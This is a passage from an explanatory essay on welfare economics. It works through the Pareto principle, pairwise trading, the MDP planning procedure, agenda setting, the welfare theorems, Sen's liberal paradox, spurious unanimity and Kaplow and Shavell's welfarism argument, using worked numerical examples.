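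To see why the theorem holds, suppose no pair can gain any longer. Then nobody would pay more coins for a little bread than its owners think it is worth, and the owners all agree on what that is, since otherwise they would trade with each other. Every good therefore has a price in coins. In any larger exchange, the goods that people receive are worth as much in total, at these prices, as the goods that they give up. Nobody's gain can exceed the price of what they receive minus the price of what they give, and those differences add up to zero. If somebody gains, somebody else must lose. (The argument assumes that people value additional units of a good less as they acquire more of it, or at least no more.)

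A trader who holds some of every good can do the same job by acting as an intermediary, a result Goldman and Starr credit to Trout Rader. They also show that if all but one trader hold the shared good, trades among three traders at a time are enough. Ostroy and Starr (1974), in *Money and the Decentralization of Exchange*, use this to explain what money is for, since it lets people reach a market equilibrium by trading in pairs with nobody directing them.

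The condition about holdings is easy to overlook. An earlier version of Cassese and Pin's paper, *Decentralized Pure Exchange Processes on Networks* (2018), reports a proof that whenever any group can trade to mutual advantage, some pair can too. Goldman and Starr's example of three traders shows that this claim is false without a restriction on who owns what.

*Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (2019) considers people who each own one home. The homes can be lined up, say by size, so that each person has an ideal and likes homes less the further they are from it in either direction. Improving swaps between pairs then always lead to an efficient allocation, but the paper proves that these swaps cannot reach some allocations that dominate the starting point, even though everyone would have accepted them.

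This can happen with just three flats. Ada has the large flat, Ben the medium one and Cleo the small one. Ada and Cleo both like the medium flat best, then the large one, then the small one. Ben prefers the small flat, then the medium one, then the large one. Only Ben and Cleo can make a swap that suits them both. After that swap, each has their first choice, so neither will trade with Ada, who still has the large flat. A three-way rotation would have given Ada the medium flat, Ben the small one and Cleo the large one, leaving all three better off than at the start. But after the swap, Cleo would have to give up the medium flat for the large one to reach that outcome, so she would not agree to it.

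### Who divides the gains

When a trade or a public project creates a surplus, somebody has to decide how to share it, and a series of such decisions can determine the final outcome. Economists worked this out most fully for the MDP procedure, which a planner uses to decide how much of a public good, such as a riverside path, to provide and how much each person should pay. The procedure is named after Edmond Malinvaud, who presented it in 1969, and Jacques Drèze and Dominique de la Vallée Poussin, who presented it independently the same year.

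Suppose Ada would pay £5 for another metre of path, Ben £4 and Cleo £3, and a metre costs £9. The planner extends the path and charges each of them what they said it was worth. That raises £12, which leaves £3 over. The planner returns this in shares fixed at the beginning. With equal shares, everyone gets £1 back. If Cleo's share is 100 per cent, she pays nothing for the metre and the others gain nothing. The planner then asks about the next metre. People usually value extra path less as the path gets longer, and the process stops when their valuations add up to no more than the cost.

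Sato (2015), in *The MDP Procedure for Public Goods and Local Strategy Proofness*, gives the procedure in continuous form. Let x be the amount of the public good, yᵢ person i's money, vᵢ the amount person i reports being willing to pay for one more unit, and c its cost. Then:

dx/dt = Σvᵢ − c

dyᵢ/dt = −vᵢ·(dx/dt) + δᵢ·(dx/dt)²

The amount of the public good rises faster when the surplus per unit is larger. Person i pays the value they reported and receives a share δᵢ of the total surplus, and the shares add up to one. If the reports are true, the payment cancels the benefit of the extra path, so person i's net gain at each moment is δᵢ(dx/dt)², which is never negative.

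*Neutrality of planning procedures in an economy with public goods* (Champsaur, 1976) proved that the MDP procedure is "neutral". *A Characterization of Strongly Locally Incentive Compatible Planning Procedures with Public Goods* (Laffont and Maskin, 1983) defines a procedure as neutral if, for every efficient outcome that nobody ranks below the start, some version of the procedure ends there. The versions of the MDP procedure differ in the shares, so whoever sets the shares can steer the group to any of these outcomes, even though nobody loses at any step.

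With two people, if person 1's share is 100 per cent, person 2's utility never changes and the process ends at the efficient outcome that gives person 1 all the gains. Giving person 2 the full share leads to the opposite outcome. Shifting the shares gradually from person 1 to person 2 moves the endpoint gradually too, so it passes through every efficient outcome in between. Laffont and Maskin use a continuity argument of this kind for a related class of procedures. *Accessibility of Pareto Optima* (Cornet, 2026) gives general conditions, covering barter as well as public goods, under which steps that harm nobody can reach every such outcome.

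The power to set shares has two limits. Sato notes that the planner can guide the outcome but cannot fix it in advance, because the planner learns people's valuations only during the process. People may also misreport those valuations to pay less. Sato and a co-author found a version of the procedure in which telling the truth is always best for someone who looks only at the immediate gain. But that version requires equal shares, so the planner loses all influence over the result. Laffont and Maskin show that with three or more people, no version of the original procedure gives everyone this incentive.

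Who trades with whom can affect the result even when people must split each gain equally. In Cassese and Pin's model, two people who trade divide the gain in utility equally. If Ada takes part in every trade, she receives half of all the gains and everyone else shares the other half, so dividing each gain fairly does not guarantee that the total is divided fairly.

### What an agenda setter can do

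A chair who knows everybody's preferences can steer the outcome simply by choosing what to propose. In the five-option example, a chair who favours person 1 can propose C and one who favours person 2 can propose B, and either proposal will pass. In the fruit trade, if only Ada may make proposals, she can offer 2 apples for 4 pears. She then has 6 of each fruit and Ben has 4 of each, which he likes exactly as much as what he had before.

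This assumes that people vote for anything better than the status quo. If they look ahead, the order still matters, but the last proposal wins instead of the first. Suppose the chair announces a vote on B and then a vote on C, with no further proposals. If B fails, C will pass, because person 2 prefers 3 to 2. Person 1 foresees this and vetoes B to get 6 instead of 3. If the chair adds a final vote on E, the same reasoning leads person 2 to veto C and person 1 to veto B, so E passes.

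*Decentralized Pure Exchange Processes on Networks* mentions traders who look ahead as an objection to models in which everyone gains at each step. It suggests counting expected future gains as part of a person's utility. That may rescue the models, but person 1's veto of B still would not show that B does any harm, just as Ben's veto did not show harm when he held out for a swing.

A few members can also set the agenda by agreeing among themselves first. Barring ties, a proposal that is efficient for them is also efficient for the whole group. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues note that a subgroup could therefore collude by entering a negotiation with efficient proposals that suit its own members. The others can still reject a proposal that makes them worse off than the status quo, but they can't object that another option would be better for everybody.

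### Bundles

Separate votes fail when each proposal hurts somebody but the losses fall on different people. Suppose a new bus stop is worth £30 to Ada and costs Ben £10, while a cycle lane is worth £30 to Ben and costs Ada £10. Ben vetoes the stop and Ada vetoes the lane, although the two together would leave each of them £20 better off. The neighbours' thirty proposals, which all failed when everyone had a veto, would pass as one package if the losses were evenly spread.

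Bundling also lets a group make exchanges that no sequence of harmless steps could produce. Ada, Ben and Cleo could rotate their flats in two swaps if Ada first took Cleo's small flat and then exchanged it for Ben's medium one. But the small flat is Ada's last choice, and Ben might change his mind or demand money once she has it. If all three sign a single contract, she avoids that risk.

For public projects, the most useful bundle is often the project and its funding. Suppose a footbridge costs £90 and is worth £60 to Ada, £40 to Ben and £10 to Cleo. If the rules split every cost equally, Cleo will veto it. If the proposal instead charges them £50, £33 and £7 respectively, all three gain. *Efficiency with Non-Convexities*, a paper on welfare economics, uses the same bundle to define a political equilibrium as a state in which no public change, combined with the taxes and subsidies that finance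 it, would win unanimous approval.

The disadvantage is that a proposer can attach a harmful measure to a popular one. If street lights are worth £30 to Ada and £10 to Ben, and a car port is worth £20 to her and costs him £5, Ben will accept the pair rather than have neither. He gains £5 instead of the £10 from the lights alone.

A group could deal with this by letting any member demand separate votes. Ben would use that right to block the car port, and the lights would pass without it as long as Ada didn't hold out. Neither of them would demand separate votes on the bus stop and the cycle lane, because both proposals would then fail.

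### Waiting

Refusing a small gain can also be worthwhile if accepting it would block a larger one. Suppose the numbers in the five-option example are thousands of pounds a year, B is available now, and E will take three years to design. Over ten years, adopting B permanently gives person 1 £10,000 more than S would, and person 2 £40,000 more. Keeping S until E is ready gives each of them £21,000 more than S alone. Person 1 should therefore veto B. If E took longer than about six years and eight months, person 1 would do better to accept B. Person 2 would prefer B however soon E arrived.

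Both people do better by adopting B temporarily than by waiting. If they adopt it for three years, with S returning afterwards unless both agree otherwise, and then move to E, person 1 gains £24,000 over the ten years and person 2 gains £33,000. Person 2 will want to renew B when it expires, but person 1 can refuse, because the status quo for that vote is S. The method works only if the group can easily reverse B. It would suit a bus timetable or a tax rate, but if B meant cutting down a wood, the group could not return to S.

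## What does efficiency say about who gets what?

In the fruit trade, every division that gives Ada as many apples as pears is efficient, even if she gets all the fruit or none of it. Haggling can lead to different efficient divisions, while a competitive market would lead to the equal one. The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics connect markets with efficiency.

### When markets are efficient

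The first theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford, firms make as much profit as they can, and supply equals demand in every market.

The theorem assumes that nobody is big enough to influence prices. It also assumes that there is a market for everything people care about, which excludes side effects such as smoke drifting over a neighbour's washing, and that buyers and sellers know what they are trading. Finally, it assumes that nobody is ever completely satisfied, so a person with money left over can always become slightly better off by spending it.

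Suppose apples and pears both cost £1. Ada's 8 apples and 2 pears are worth £10, and so are Ben's 2 apples and 8 pears. Each does best by trading for 5 of each fruit. Any bundle Ada likes better than that must cost more than £10, since otherwise she would have bought it. Any bundle Ben likes at least as much as his 5 of each must cost at least £10. Two such bundles would together cost more than £20, but all 20 pieces of fruit are worth only £20. The same argument applies if Ben is the one who gains, so no other division dominates this one.

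The general proof has the same steps. Let p be the list of prices, xᵢ the bundle that person i buys, and x′ᵢ the bundle that person i would have under an alternative that dominates the market outcome. If person i strictly prefers x′ᵢ, it must cost more than xᵢ. If person i is indifferent, x′ᵢ must cost at least as much as xᵢ, because otherwise person i could have bought it and spent the change on something better. Adding up over everyone gives:

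Σ p·x′ᵢ > Σ p·xᵢ

The right-hand side is the value of everything the economy has to share out. The alternative would therefore cost more than the economy's resources are worth at market prices. Firms cannot make up the difference by producing other things, because they have already chosen the most valuable production at those prices. The alternative is impossible, so the market outcome is efficient.

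The proof holds however much each person owns. Shalizi (2011), in *Dives and Lazarus*, illustrates this with a market that gives a turkey to a rich man, Dives, while a poor man, Lazarus, starves. In the comments, Shalizi adds that Lazarus would starve even if Dives were willing to spend only 11 cents on the turkey. The outcome is efficient because giving Lazarus the turkey would leave Dives without it. The outcome would also have been efficient if Lazarus had owned the turkey and refused to sell it at any price.

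### Choosing among efficient outcomes

The second theorem is that a market can produce any efficient allocation if the government first redistributes purchasing power in the right way. Suppose a government wants Ada to have 7 of each fruit and Ben 3. It can take four pears from Ben and give them to Ada, which makes her holdings worth £14 and his £6. She then swaps an apple for one of his pears at the market rate, and they reach the intended division. In an economy with millions of people and goods, the government could likewise leave the details of production and trade to the market.

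This theorem also requires preferences to be convex, which means that someone who is indifferent between two bundles likes any mixture of them at least as much. Without convexity, the theorem can fail. Suppose Ada makes salads that need equal numbers of apples and pears, while Ben makes jam and would rather have ten of one fruit than five of each. Giving each person five apples and five pears is efficient, because Ben could gain only by getting more of one fruit, which would leave Ada with fewer salads, and Ada could gain only if Ben had less of both. But Ben would not keep that bundle at any prices. He would sell his five of the more expensive fruit and buy at least five more of the cheaper one, which would give him at least ten of the cheaper fruit.

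Large fixed costs cause a similar problem in production. If an extra crossing of a bridge costs nothing, charging for it keeps some people off the bridge for no benefit. But a firm that charged nothing could not recover the cost of building the bridge.

The redistribution must also use lump-sum transfers, which are payments or taxes whose size nobody can alter by changing their behaviour. A tax on selling pears would not qualify. It would make buyers pay more than sellers received, which would prevent some swaps that benefit both sides.

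Most people's main asset is their ability to earn, so a government would have to tax ability, which it cannot observe. Suppose some people can earn £60,000 a year by working full time and others only £20,000. The government wants to take £15,000 from each of the more able and give £15,000 to each of the less able, but it sees only their earnings. An able woman who works full time keeps £45,000. If she works a third as much, she earns £20,000, appears less able and receives £15,000, which leaves her with £35,000 and far more free time. The intended lump sum therefore acts as a 75 per cent tax on her last £40,000 of earnings.

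A tax that takes the same amount from everyone would be a true lump sum, but it could not move money from the able to the less able. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) criticize the new welfare economics for assuming that all lump-sum transfers were feasible. They consider its neglect of what governments can know one of its most serious faults.

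### Nero and the burning of Rome

If Ada has all 20 pieces of fruit and always wants more, the division is efficient because she would veto any change, as Jones would when he owned all the apples and bananas. If she had no use for more than 15 pieces, giving Ben the other five would be a Pareto improvement. Neither the size of her share nor the possibility that Ben will starve makes any difference to the test.

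Sen remarked that a society can be Pareto-optimal, meaning Pareto-efficient, "and still perfectly disgusting" (quoted in Quoteslyfe's *Amartya Sen Quotes*). His example was the emperor Nero, who according to legend enjoyed watching Rome burn. If saving the city would have made Nero worse off, then letting it burn was Pareto-optimal, no matter how many Romans lost their homes.

The example assumes that the Romans had nothing to offer Nero. If he would have given up the fire in exchange for a new palace, and the citizens would rather have built one than lost their homes, letting Rome burn was inefficient. Like that trade, saving the city and giving him nothing would have been efficient, because pleasing Nero would then have made the citizens worse off. Efficiency alone gives no reason to prefer giving Nero nothing to rewarding him for sparing Rome.

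Glick and Lozada point out that the standard textbooks assume that nobody has preferences like Nero's. Even if his pleasure in the fire should not count, excluding such preferences does not help Ben, because Ada's wish to keep her own fruit is an ordinary one.

An inefficient outcome can even be better than an efficient one. Before Ada and Ben trade, their division is inefficient, but most people would prefer it to one in which Ada has everything. Glick and Lozada quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who called it a "common error" to think that society should always prefer an efficient state to an inefficient one. The philosopher John Broome, reviewing Sen's *On Ethics and Economics* in the *London Review of Books*, argued that economists began making this error after they gave up comparisons between people. His example was free trade, which is better for people in rich countries and worse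 for people in poor ones than tariffs that favour the poor countries.

### A complaint about efficiency and a complaint about the filter

An efficient society can be extremely unequal. This is a reason not to treat efficiency as sufficient, but it does not justify tolerating the inequality. Someone who cares about both efficiency and equality can favour dividing the fruit equally, which is also efficient. The definition of efficiency does not forbid moving to an equal division from one in which Ada has everything.

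The Pareto filter does forbid taking a pear from Ada to give to Ben, even if Ben will starve without it. This is a stronger complaint, because efficiency leaves the choice between the two divisions open, while the filter settles it in favour of whoever already has more. A defender could reply that the filter protects the poor too, since Ada could not take Ben's last pear either. But it protects much more for someone with 19 pieces of fruit than for someone with one.

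The filter does allow redistribution that the rich themselves want. Suppose ten rich people each value an extra pound for a poor neighbour at 20p. None of them will give a pound alone, since they would pay £1 for a benefit worth 20p to them. But a tax of 10p on each would raise the pound and leave each of them 10p better off. Under the filter, though, one rich person who does not care about the neighbour can block the tax.

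### Markets for efficiency, transfers for fairness

*Equity and the Pareto Principle* reports that economists often answer complaints about inequality by saying that Pareto's principle concerns efficiency and was never meant to settle who should get what. On this view, the government should let markets make the economy efficient and use taxes and transfers to make it fair. The argument for this division is the second welfare theorem. According to Econlib, Enrico Barone outlined the two welfare theorems in 1908 and Oskar Lange proved them in 1942, and some readers took the second as a plan for socialism in which a planner sets the distribution and a market does the rest.

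Suppose a government wants to help Ben, who mostly owns pears, and orders that each pear trade for two apples. At that price Ada buys only one pear. She ends with 6 apples and 3 pears, worth 18 to her on the earlier scale, and Ben has 4 apples and 7 pears, worth 28 to him. The government could instead transfer one apple from Ada to Ben and let them trade freely. At the market price of one apple per pear, Ada would end with 4.5 of each fruit, worth 20.25, and Ben with 5.5 of each, worth 30.25. Both would be better off than under the price control.

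This is a good argument against price controls, if the government can make the transfer. But it does not help anyone who has adopted the Pareto filter. Without intervention, Ada would have had 5 of each fruit, worth 25, so she would veto the transfer as well as the price control.

Glick and Lozada add that economists cannot work out what is best to produce until somebody settles the distribution. Suppose half the population likes only apples, the other half likes only bananas, and growing either takes only labour. A market will grow mostly apples if the apple-eaters have most of the skills, and mostly bananas if the banana-eaters do.

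Glick and Lozada also use the second theorem to argue that more equality need not mean less output, since redistributing the fruit does not reduce the amount of it. They acknowledge that this is only a model, and they cite as historical evidence that the American economy grew faster in the decades of the New Deal consensus than after 1980. That comparison is weak because the two periods differed in many other ways. The fruit example also assumes lump-sum transfers, which real governments can't make.

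### What markets miss when people cannot see everything

The proposal to leave efficiency to markets also depends on the first theorem, whose assumptions rarely hold. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that when information is imperfect or markets are missing, market outcomes are generally not even "constrained efficient", meaning that a government could improve on them even with no better information than private firms have.

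They use drinking and car accidents as an example. Suppose 1,000 identical people each buy 100 bottles of alcohol a year, and every bottle adds 50p to the accident claims their insurer pays. The insurer cannot see who drinks, so it spreads the cost over everybody's premiums. Someone who buys another bottle therefore pays only a twentieth of a penny of its accident cost.

Now suppose the government taxes each bottle at 10p and returns the revenue in equal payments, and each person buys two fewer bottles. Claims fall by £1 per person, and so do premiums. People valued each of those two bottles at only 0p to 10p more than its untaxed price, so each person loses about 10p in total by giving them up. Everyone is about 90p better off. Raising the tax further helps until it reaches 50p, when the value above the untaxed price of the next bottle given up equals the cost of the accidents avoided.

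Greenwald and Stiglitz's general argument has the same structure. Let R be the money that a government has left after it taxes a good at rate t and pays everyone enough to keep them as well off as before. If x is the amount of the good that people buy, then:

dR/dt = t·(dx/dt) + Π − B

Π is the change in profits caused by things that have no price of their own, such as how carefully people drive. B is the extra income that households need because of changes in those things, and it is negative when they benefit. Ordinary price effects do not appear, because sellers gain whatever buyers lose from a higher price. When t is zero, the first term disappears. Unless Π and B happen to cancel, either a small tax or a small subsidy leaves the government with money to distribute.

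In total, such effects are no smaller in a large economy. In a town of 2,000 people, each bottle would add half as much to each premium but affect twice as many premiums, so the total cost would still be 50p.

Missing insurance creates a similar problem. Suppose herders cannot insure against drought, so they keep extra cattle and all sell them when a drought comes. Each extra animal sold slightly lowers the price for the other herders. Buyers gain whatever the herders lose, but the herders lose it when they most need money. Before a drought, herders would therefore pay more to secure a higher drought price than buyers would demand for accepting it. A small tax on keeping cattle would raise that price by reducing drought sales, and could benefit both groups if buyers were compensated.

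Making everyone better off is harder when people differ. Someone who buys 400 bottles would pay about £40 in tax and get back less than £11. Greenwald and Stiglitz argue that if a government can tax more goods than there are types of people, it can generally offset such losses by adjusting taxes on other goods, without knowing each person's type. That condition is hard to meet if almost everybody has different habits. Their analysis also leaves out politics, and they concede that critics may therefore deny that a real improvement is available, as Calabresi would.

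Economists disagree about how general the result is. Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1994), in *Information and economic efficiency*, explain that some papers find such markets constrained efficient and others do not because the papers make different assumptions. Prescott and Townsend (1984), in *Pareto Optima and Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, show that markets can reach efficient outcomes in some economies where insurers cannot see how careful people are. They find that efficiency is much harder to reach when insurance buyers differ in ways that only the buyers know. *Information-Constrained Optima with Retrading* restores constrained efficiency in another case by letting people contract in advance on the conditions that will determine later prices.

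These results depend on which contracts people can write. If the insurer could see how much each customer drank, it could charge 50p a bottle, and the tax would add nothing. Greenwald and Stiglitz accept this, so the practical question for alcohol is whether insurers can monitor individual drinking or the government can tax it more easily.

Imperfect information also undermines the plan to use separate instruments, because the distribution of wealth can change how much an economy produces. Greenwald and Stiglitz mention sharecropping as a case in which people do not bear the full costs of their actions. Suppose a tenant farmer gives half of his harvest to a landlord. An extra day's work would add £60 to the harvest, and the tenant would do it for £40, but he would keep only £30, so he doesn't work the extra day. The landlord cannot pay him for working harder because she cannot see how hard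 he works. With a fixed rent he would keep the whole £60, but he would also bear the whole loss from a bad harvest, and he is too poor to take that risk.

If the tenant had some savings, he could take that risk and do the extra work. But under the Pareto filter, nobody may tax the landlord to give him those savings unless she gets as much in return. He could promise to repay her from his larger harvests, but paying her a share would again weaken his reason to work, and a fixed repayment would leave him with the risk.

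## Must everyone prefer the change, or must it be better for everyone?

The landlord would veto a tax that gave her tenant some savings, because she would have to pay it. Suppose instead that a charity gave him the money. He would work the extra day, and she would get half of the larger harvest. She might still prefer that he not get the money, because she likes being the only person in the village with money in the bank. Whether the gift is a Pareto improvement depends on whether the test is about her preferences or how well her life goes.

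The preference version of the Pareto principle is the dominance test from the courtyard example, which compares options by people's preferences. Under the wellbeing version, x is better than y if everyone's life goes at least as well in x as in y and at least one person's goes better. The theorems about vetoes apply to both versions because they require only that each person has a ranking of the options, whether by preference or by wellbeing.

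Economists have often treated preferring a change and being better off with it as the same thing. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, quotes a respected welfare economist, J. de V. Graaff, who in 1957 defined a person's welfare as identical with their preferences. Mongin replies that he himself might prefer to keep smoking even if stopping would be better for him overall, even counting the frustrated craving.

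The preference and welfare versions of the rule can conflict even when everyone agrees. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all prefer cheap fireproof panels to timber for the garden shed, not knowing that the panels contain asbestos. Timber would be better for all three. People can also knowingly prefer what is worse for them. The three might each want to give £50 to famine relief, knowing that it will leave them poorer and no happier. Two feuding neighbours might each be willing to lose their balcony if the other lost theirs too. Demolishing both balconies would satisfy both neighbours' preferences but leave them worse off, with nowhere to sit outside.

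A unanimous vote also differs from a unanimous preference. Mongin points out that a candidate can win every vote even when some voters prefer someone else but vote tactically.

### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

The preference version also conflicts with the idea that some matters are a person's own business. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagined two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes.

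| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | the prude reads it | the lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | the prude reads it | the lewd reader reads it | nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would like to read it, but he would rather see the prude made to read it.

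Suppose each man has the final say between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The lewd reader wants to read it, so society must rank "the lewd reader reads it" above "nobody reads it". The prude does not want to read it, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd reader, so by the Pareto principle, society must rank "the prude reads it" above "the lewd reader reads it". These three rankings form a cycle, so whichever option society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

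Sen proved that this can happen whenever at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. Suppose person 1 decides between a and b, and person 2 decides between c and d. Person 1 ranks the options d, a, b, c, person 2 ranks them b, c, d, a, and everyone else puts d above a and b above c. Society then prefers a to b by person 1's right, b to c by unanimity, c to d by person 2's right, and d to a by unanimity. If the two pairs have one option in common, as in the book case, the circle has three steps. If the pairs are the same, the two rights contradict each other as soon as the people disagree.

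The proof uses only unrestricted domain, the rights and the weak Pareto principle. Relaxing independence or transitivity, which helped with Arrow's theorem, does not help here because the proof uses neither condition.

The wellbeing version can give the opposite result. Suppose each man's life is affected only by what he reads himself, and that the prude would have an unpleasant week reading the book while the lewd reader would have a pleasant one. Then both men are better off if the lewd reader reads it than if the prude does. That is also what happens if each man decides for himself. The conflict returns if the prude loses sleep over the thought of the other man reading, because somebody must then decide whether that distress counts.

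### Ignoring meddlesome preferences, or trading rights

One reply is to ignore preferences about other people's private affairs. If the prude's preferences concerned only his own reading, he would not care whether the lewd reader or nobody had the book. He would no longer prefer reading it himself to letting the lewd reader have it, so the unanimous preference that completes the circle would disappear.

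Sen hoped that people would come to respect each other's personal choices, which would remove the problem. If they don't, a rule can only disregard their preferences about other people's choices, which means overriding a unanimous preference. That may be reasonable, but it gives up the preference version of the Pareto rule. Somebody also has to decide which preferences are meddlesome. A neighbour's dislike of the novel seems to qualify and her dislike of midnight drumming does not, but her wish that Ben would stop drinking is harder to classify.

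According to *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, restricting the allowed preferences is a standard way out of the paradox but does not fit easily with the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Pettit holds that people are free only if others lack the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not those others want to interfere.

Another reply is to let people trade their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd reader promises not to, and both would gladly agree. In 1974 Gibbard, who proved the theorem about oligarchies, proposed a weaker account of rights that allows such contracts and never conflicts with the Pareto principle.

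In *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency in Economic Analysis of Law*, the legal scholar Bruce Chapman doubts that the trade would work among many people. In his version, the library has many copies of the book. People like Patrick object to it, and people like Herbert admire it. Patrick would most like nobody to read it, then only the Patricks, then only the Herberts, and last everyone. Herbert would most like everyone to read it, then only the Patricks, who have most to learn from it, then only the Herberts, and last nobody.

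Patrick is better off not reading the book whatever Herbert does, and Herbert is better off reading it whatever Patrick does. So only the Herberts read it, although everyone would prefer that only the Patricks did. A contract between the two groups would fix this, but each Patrick would rather leave the reading to the other Patricks, and each Herbert would rather leave the abstaining to the other Herberts. If an official ordered the Patricks to read and the Herberts not to, every Patrick would have a reason to pose as a Herbert, and vice versa.

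Even with only two people, somebody would have to make sure that the prude was reading and not just turning the pages. It's also unclear why a right to sign such a contract should bind people who haven't signed it. If the prude and the lewd reader keep their rights and each does as he likes, the preference version still ranks the result below the outcome in which the prude reads the book. Chapman suggests that people who value the right to choose their own books may accept an outcome that everyone likes less. This seems right for a private matter like reading, where little is lost. It would be harder to accept if the matter were less private and everyone stood to lose their savings.

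### A duel that both men want

Agreement can also depend on a mistake, and we can know there is one without knowing who made it. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either can back out. Each assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If a man thinks he will win with probability q, fighting is worth q − 5(1 − q), or 6q − 5, to him, so he prefers to fight only if q is above 5/6. Both men are at least 85 per cent sure of winning, so both want to fight.

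Those beliefs can't both be right, because the two chances of winning must add up to 100 per cent. If the men are equally good shots, the duel is worth −2 to each. If one is good enough to have a sensible reason to fight, the other would be foolish to fight him. The preference version still ranks the duel above no duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, though they don't claim that society should forbid it.

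Mongin, who first presented his paper in 1997, calls this "spurious unanimity". He gives the example of a poor country that could have a bridge to a rich neighbour at no cost. Everyone supports the bridge. Some citizens want to end their old way of life and expect the bridge to do that. The rest want a little more convenience without losing that way of life, and expect the bridge to provide it. Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for approving the bridge, that a bare preference isn't a reason, and that the citizens' own reasons contradict each other. The observer therefore can't conclude anything from their agreement, for or against the bridge.

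Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the end of the old way of life but slightly regrets the added comfort, because comfortable people make political demands. The other group welcomes the comfort but slightly regrets losing the old way of life. Both groups support the bridge on balance, but Mongin thinks their agreement still carries no weight.

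This extension is less convincing. When Ada and Ben trade apples for pears, they also agree for opposite reasons, and the trade is good for both because their tastes differ. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish differences in taste from differences in belief, because only beliefs can be wrong. In the bridge case without uncertainty, nobody is mistaken about what will happen. Mongin's argument works best if the citizens are judging what would be good for the country, since their judgements then contradict each other. If they are only reporting what suits them, the case resembles the fruit trade.

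### Which agreements to respect

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that society should respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes that matter. Their theorem assumes that society, like each individual, compares options by adding up the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Society then respects such agreements about indifference exactly when its values u₀ and probabilities P₀ have this form:

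u₀ = Σaᵢuᵢ + a constant, and P₀ = ΣbᵢPᵢ, with Σbᵢ = 1

Here uᵢ and Pᵢ are person i's values and probabilities. If the two men's values are weighted equally, society's value is −4 whoever wins the duel and 0 if nobody fights, so society prefers no duel. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so this answer relies on the comparisons between people that Robbins thought lay outside science. Without the restriction, society must respect every unanimous preference, even a spurious one. Mongin reports that society must then adopt one individual's probabilities or values as its own, or it cannot form consistent preferences.

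Besides unanimous preference, the 2013 proposal requires that some single set of beliefs would make the change attractive to everyone involved. The duel fails this test because no probability of the first man winning is both above 5/6 and below 1/6. Ordinary insurance passes it. Suppose Ada pays Ben £12 to cover a possible loss of £100. She puts the chance of the loss at 15 per cent and he puts it at 5 per cent. If both put it at 10 per cent, Ben would expect to make £2, and Ada might still pay to avoid the risk.

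A contrasting principle respects unanimity when people share the relevant tastes but not beliefs, as when several doctors who all want the patient to live recommend the same operation. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) credits this principle to Danan and colleagues, who showed that it also leads society to add up individual values.

Even people with the same tastes and the same probabilities can be unanimously wrong. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn containing, say, 90 black balls and 10 white ones, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks both whether the total number of white balls they drew is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and so answers "odd" with 90 per cent confidence. Someone who drew a black ball answers "even". If both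 answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two and their shared answer is certainly wrong.

If the two people told each other their answers, they would both change their minds. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the 2004 proposal can commit society to a choice that everyone would reject after pooling what they know. It adds that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the proposal could pool the information for them. Members of a real committee should explain their reasons before they vote, since a show of hands would not reveal what the two people saw.

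### Can anything but welfare count?

The objections so far have been to particular kinds of agreement. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, the legal scholars and economists Kaplow and Shavell (2001) instead used the Pareto principle to argue against everyone who thinks that something besides individual utility, such as fair punishment or keeping a promise, matters in judging a policy.

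Suppose a score F ranks complete descriptions of the world. If F depends on anything besides people's utilities, there must be two situations, a and b, in which each person has the same utility in both but the scores differ, say F(a) > F(b). Now give each person in b a little more of something they all want, such as money, and call the result b⁺. Everyone prefers b⁺ to b, and so to a. But if F is continuous, a small enough gift changes the score only slightly, so F still ranks a above b⁺ even though everyone prefers b⁺.

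The promise to the courtyard's dead owner illustrates this proof. Suppose all three neighbours are now indifferent between the car park and a certain garden. The council gives the car park ten extra points because keeping it keeps the promise, and gives an option one point for every £1 it brings each neighbour. If the garden comes with a grant of £9 for each neighbour, all three prefer it, but the council still ranks the car park one point higher.

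The council could avoid this by using the promise only to break ties. One extra penny for each neighbour would then be enough for it to choose the garden, and it would never oppose a unanimous preference. But its ranking would jump at the first penny, which violates continuity. Woo (2018) calls the continuity assumption problematic and proves the theorem from a weaker one, that small errors must not have large effects on the ranking. The council therefore has a reason to avoid the tie-breaking method, since a slight error in measuring anyone's gain could reverse its decision.

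Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang accepted the theorem for a single society with given preferences. They objected that social choice theorists also use "welfarism" to mean applying the same formula to every society, whatever its members prefer, and that the theorem does not establish this without further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but thought the point irrelevant, because someone who wants the punishment to fit the crime already gives weight to more than utility within a single society.

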